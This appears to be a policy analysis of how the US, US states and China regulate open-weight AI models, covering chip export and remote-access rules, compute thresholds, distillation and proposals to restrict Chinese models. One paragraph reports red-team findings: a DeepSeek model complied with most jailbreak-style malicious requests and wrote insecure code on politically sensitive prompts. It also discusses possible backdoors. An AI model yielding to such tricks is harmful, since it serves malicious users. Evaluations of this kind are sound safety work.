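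Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to begin, that it would not enforce them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older limits on selling chips to China stayed in place. The government formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, as part of another rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

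A government could control exports of open weights only by stopping their publication, because anything on an American website is available almost everywhere. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little to prevent misuse at home. The controls might also be unconstitutional. In 2000 an American appeals court held, in a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether the amendment protects weights, which nobody can read.

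### Renting chips abroad

American limits on chip exports had a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips while data centres there sold computing power to China.

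The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or about 20 other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable. Suppliers therefore have to ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

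The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the limit, its operator needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and VOA reports that officials will decide case by case. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except those by American companies that meet reporting requirements.

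The department maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since October 2023. This claim surprised many people in the industry because the earlier rule did not explicitly mention rented computing.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) passes on TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in typical training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice:

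*750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second*

| Task | Computing needed (FLOP) | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on 300 million tokens | 5.8 × 10^19 | About 3 minutes |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | About 7 months |
| Reaching the European line | 10^25 | About 13 months |
| Training a model ten times as large as Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^25 | About 6 years |

("Large" here refers to training compute, and lower-precision training would be faster.) Without a licence, a Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to fine-tune any existing model and, if it is patient, to train one like Kimi K2.5. But it can't train a much more demanding flagship in a reasonable time. This fits the rule's purpose, which Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes as limiting the use of American chips for training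 China's best models.

The rule may already be delaying some Chinese releases, though the evidence for this is thin.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, treats open releases much like closed ones. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used in later fine-tuning. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases them.

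Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. California can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let the state block a release. A developer can still publish a model's weights after honestly reporting that other people could modify the model to be dangerous.

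New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the Californian law, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days.

A well-funded start-up that earns little could escape California's stricter duties, but Amazon, Meta and Nvidia could not. The same is true of the financial thresholds that Anthropic proposes.

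Illinois has laws on the use of AI that apply equally to open and closed models. One, from August 2025, forbids companies to offer AI therapy in place of a licensed professional. Another makes employers responsible if they use AI in a way that discriminates against workers or applicants. An employer that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own server has the same duties as one that pays for OpenAI's models. The authorities can enforce these laws because patients and job applicants can complain. Enforcement would be harder against someone who uses a model in secret.

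### What China asks of open developers

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers of many such services must pass a security assessment and register their models with the authorities. The rules apply to Moonshot's own chatbot, but they were not written to cover foreign users who download the weights.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has paid more attention to open models. In a 2024 document, since replaced by a national standard, it told companies building a public service on someone else's model to use a registered one. This kept open models under some official control inside China, since a company could not simply download a foreign model and offer it to the public.

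The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, lists open-source models as a source of risk. It warns that faults in a base model can pass to the models people build on it, and that open-source models make it easier for criminals to create malicious versions. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties for developers that ignore it. Chinese companies can find procedures for deciding when to hold back a model in voluntary frameworks. Concordia AI wrote one for frontier models with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025, and the one for open-weight models with Z.AI in November 2026.

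Chinese rules therefore seem to give the authorities a good deal of power over what people in China can use, but much less over how people abroad use Chinese developers' weights. The government could probably stop a release, whatever the published rules require.

### Why laws use compute thresholds

Most of these rules apply above a set amount of training computing, and critics argue that this misses dangerous models. Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained with less than 6% of California's threshold and 58% of the European one, yet its capabilities were close to GPT-5's. Specialised biological models can be much smaller. As training methods improve, a growing number of capable models will fall below any fixed threshold.

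Distilled models are another gap. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model on 800,000 of R1's answers, it used a Qwen model from Alibaba as the starting point. By the same rule of thumb as before, Qwen's original training on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them added:

*6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP*

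This raised the total by about 0.02%, but the model became much better at mathematics. New York's legislators noticed the problem, and the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, which is far more than DeepSeek's would have cost.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. Training compute also doesn't account for later changes, such as better tools and longer runs, that can greatly improve a model.

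Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in the same year. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it to some extent, and the filter exempts almost every small company and university. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but somebody has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test.

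This argument is a good defence of thresholds for the models they catch, since a harmless model above the threshold only means some unnecessary testing for its developer. But a dangerous model below the threshold may not be tested at all, and if its weights are public, nobody can correct the mistake later. The Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only if it hears about them in time.

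To filter open models, a regulator could therefore also consider general benchmark scores, whether the developer trained the model on biological data, and whether the model is derived from one that has already exceeded the threshold. The regulator could easily ask about all three before release, though a developer who wanted to avoid the rules could lie about the last two.

### Banning foreign models or rewarding domestic ones

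American officials have considered several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios, one was to let American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put the developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence.

The administration has forbidden civilian federal agencies to use DeepSeek's products, according to The Insider's *Администрация Трампа собирается обязать компании США раскрывать использование китайских ИИ-моделей*. But by mid-October it had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). In November officials were discussing a milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.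 Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions.

A ban would reach cloud companies and businesses that obey the law, and could protect those businesses from faults in the models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, collects some evidence of such faults. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet.

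These results concern older models, and GLM-5.2 has since resisted publicly known hijacking attacks. The institute acknowledges no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Openness doesn't seem to be the cause, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the institute's own comparison. A rule requiring any model in a sensitive system to pass such tests would address the faults more directly than a rule based on nationality.

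A ban would do very little to prevent deliberate misuse, for the reasons Amodei gives. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that restricting American developers would hardly stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

The Manhattan Institute instead proposes a "safe harbour" from antitrust law, which leading American developers want so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. In return, they would promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies would then have a good domestic alternative to Chinese models and could plan around it. The House committees' report on Chinese models also favours building up the American supply, which Uren thinks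 is its best idea.

This proposal has a better chance of changing what honest companies use, because they choose Chinese models largely for price and flexibility. It also makes testing a condition of release, which the White House framework does not do for open models. The institute admits that the acceptable range is narrow, since the models must be good enough to compete, safe enough to publish and not so valuable that their developers lose by giving them away.

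The schedule could undermine the evaluation. A developer that must publish a model by a certain date to keep its legal protection will want the model to pass, and so will the officials who want an American competitor to Qwen. The agreement would need to let a developer miss a date without penalty when a model fails. The evaluators would also have to test modified versions, because people will modify an American model as readily as a Chinese one.

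Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but would still require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether their models are open or closed. American regulators could enforce that requirement against Amazon or Nvidia, but neither it nor a ban would stop Moonshot, a Chinese developer, from publishing a dangerous model. For Chinese releases, they would need Beijing to adopt a similar requirement, or defences that work without one.
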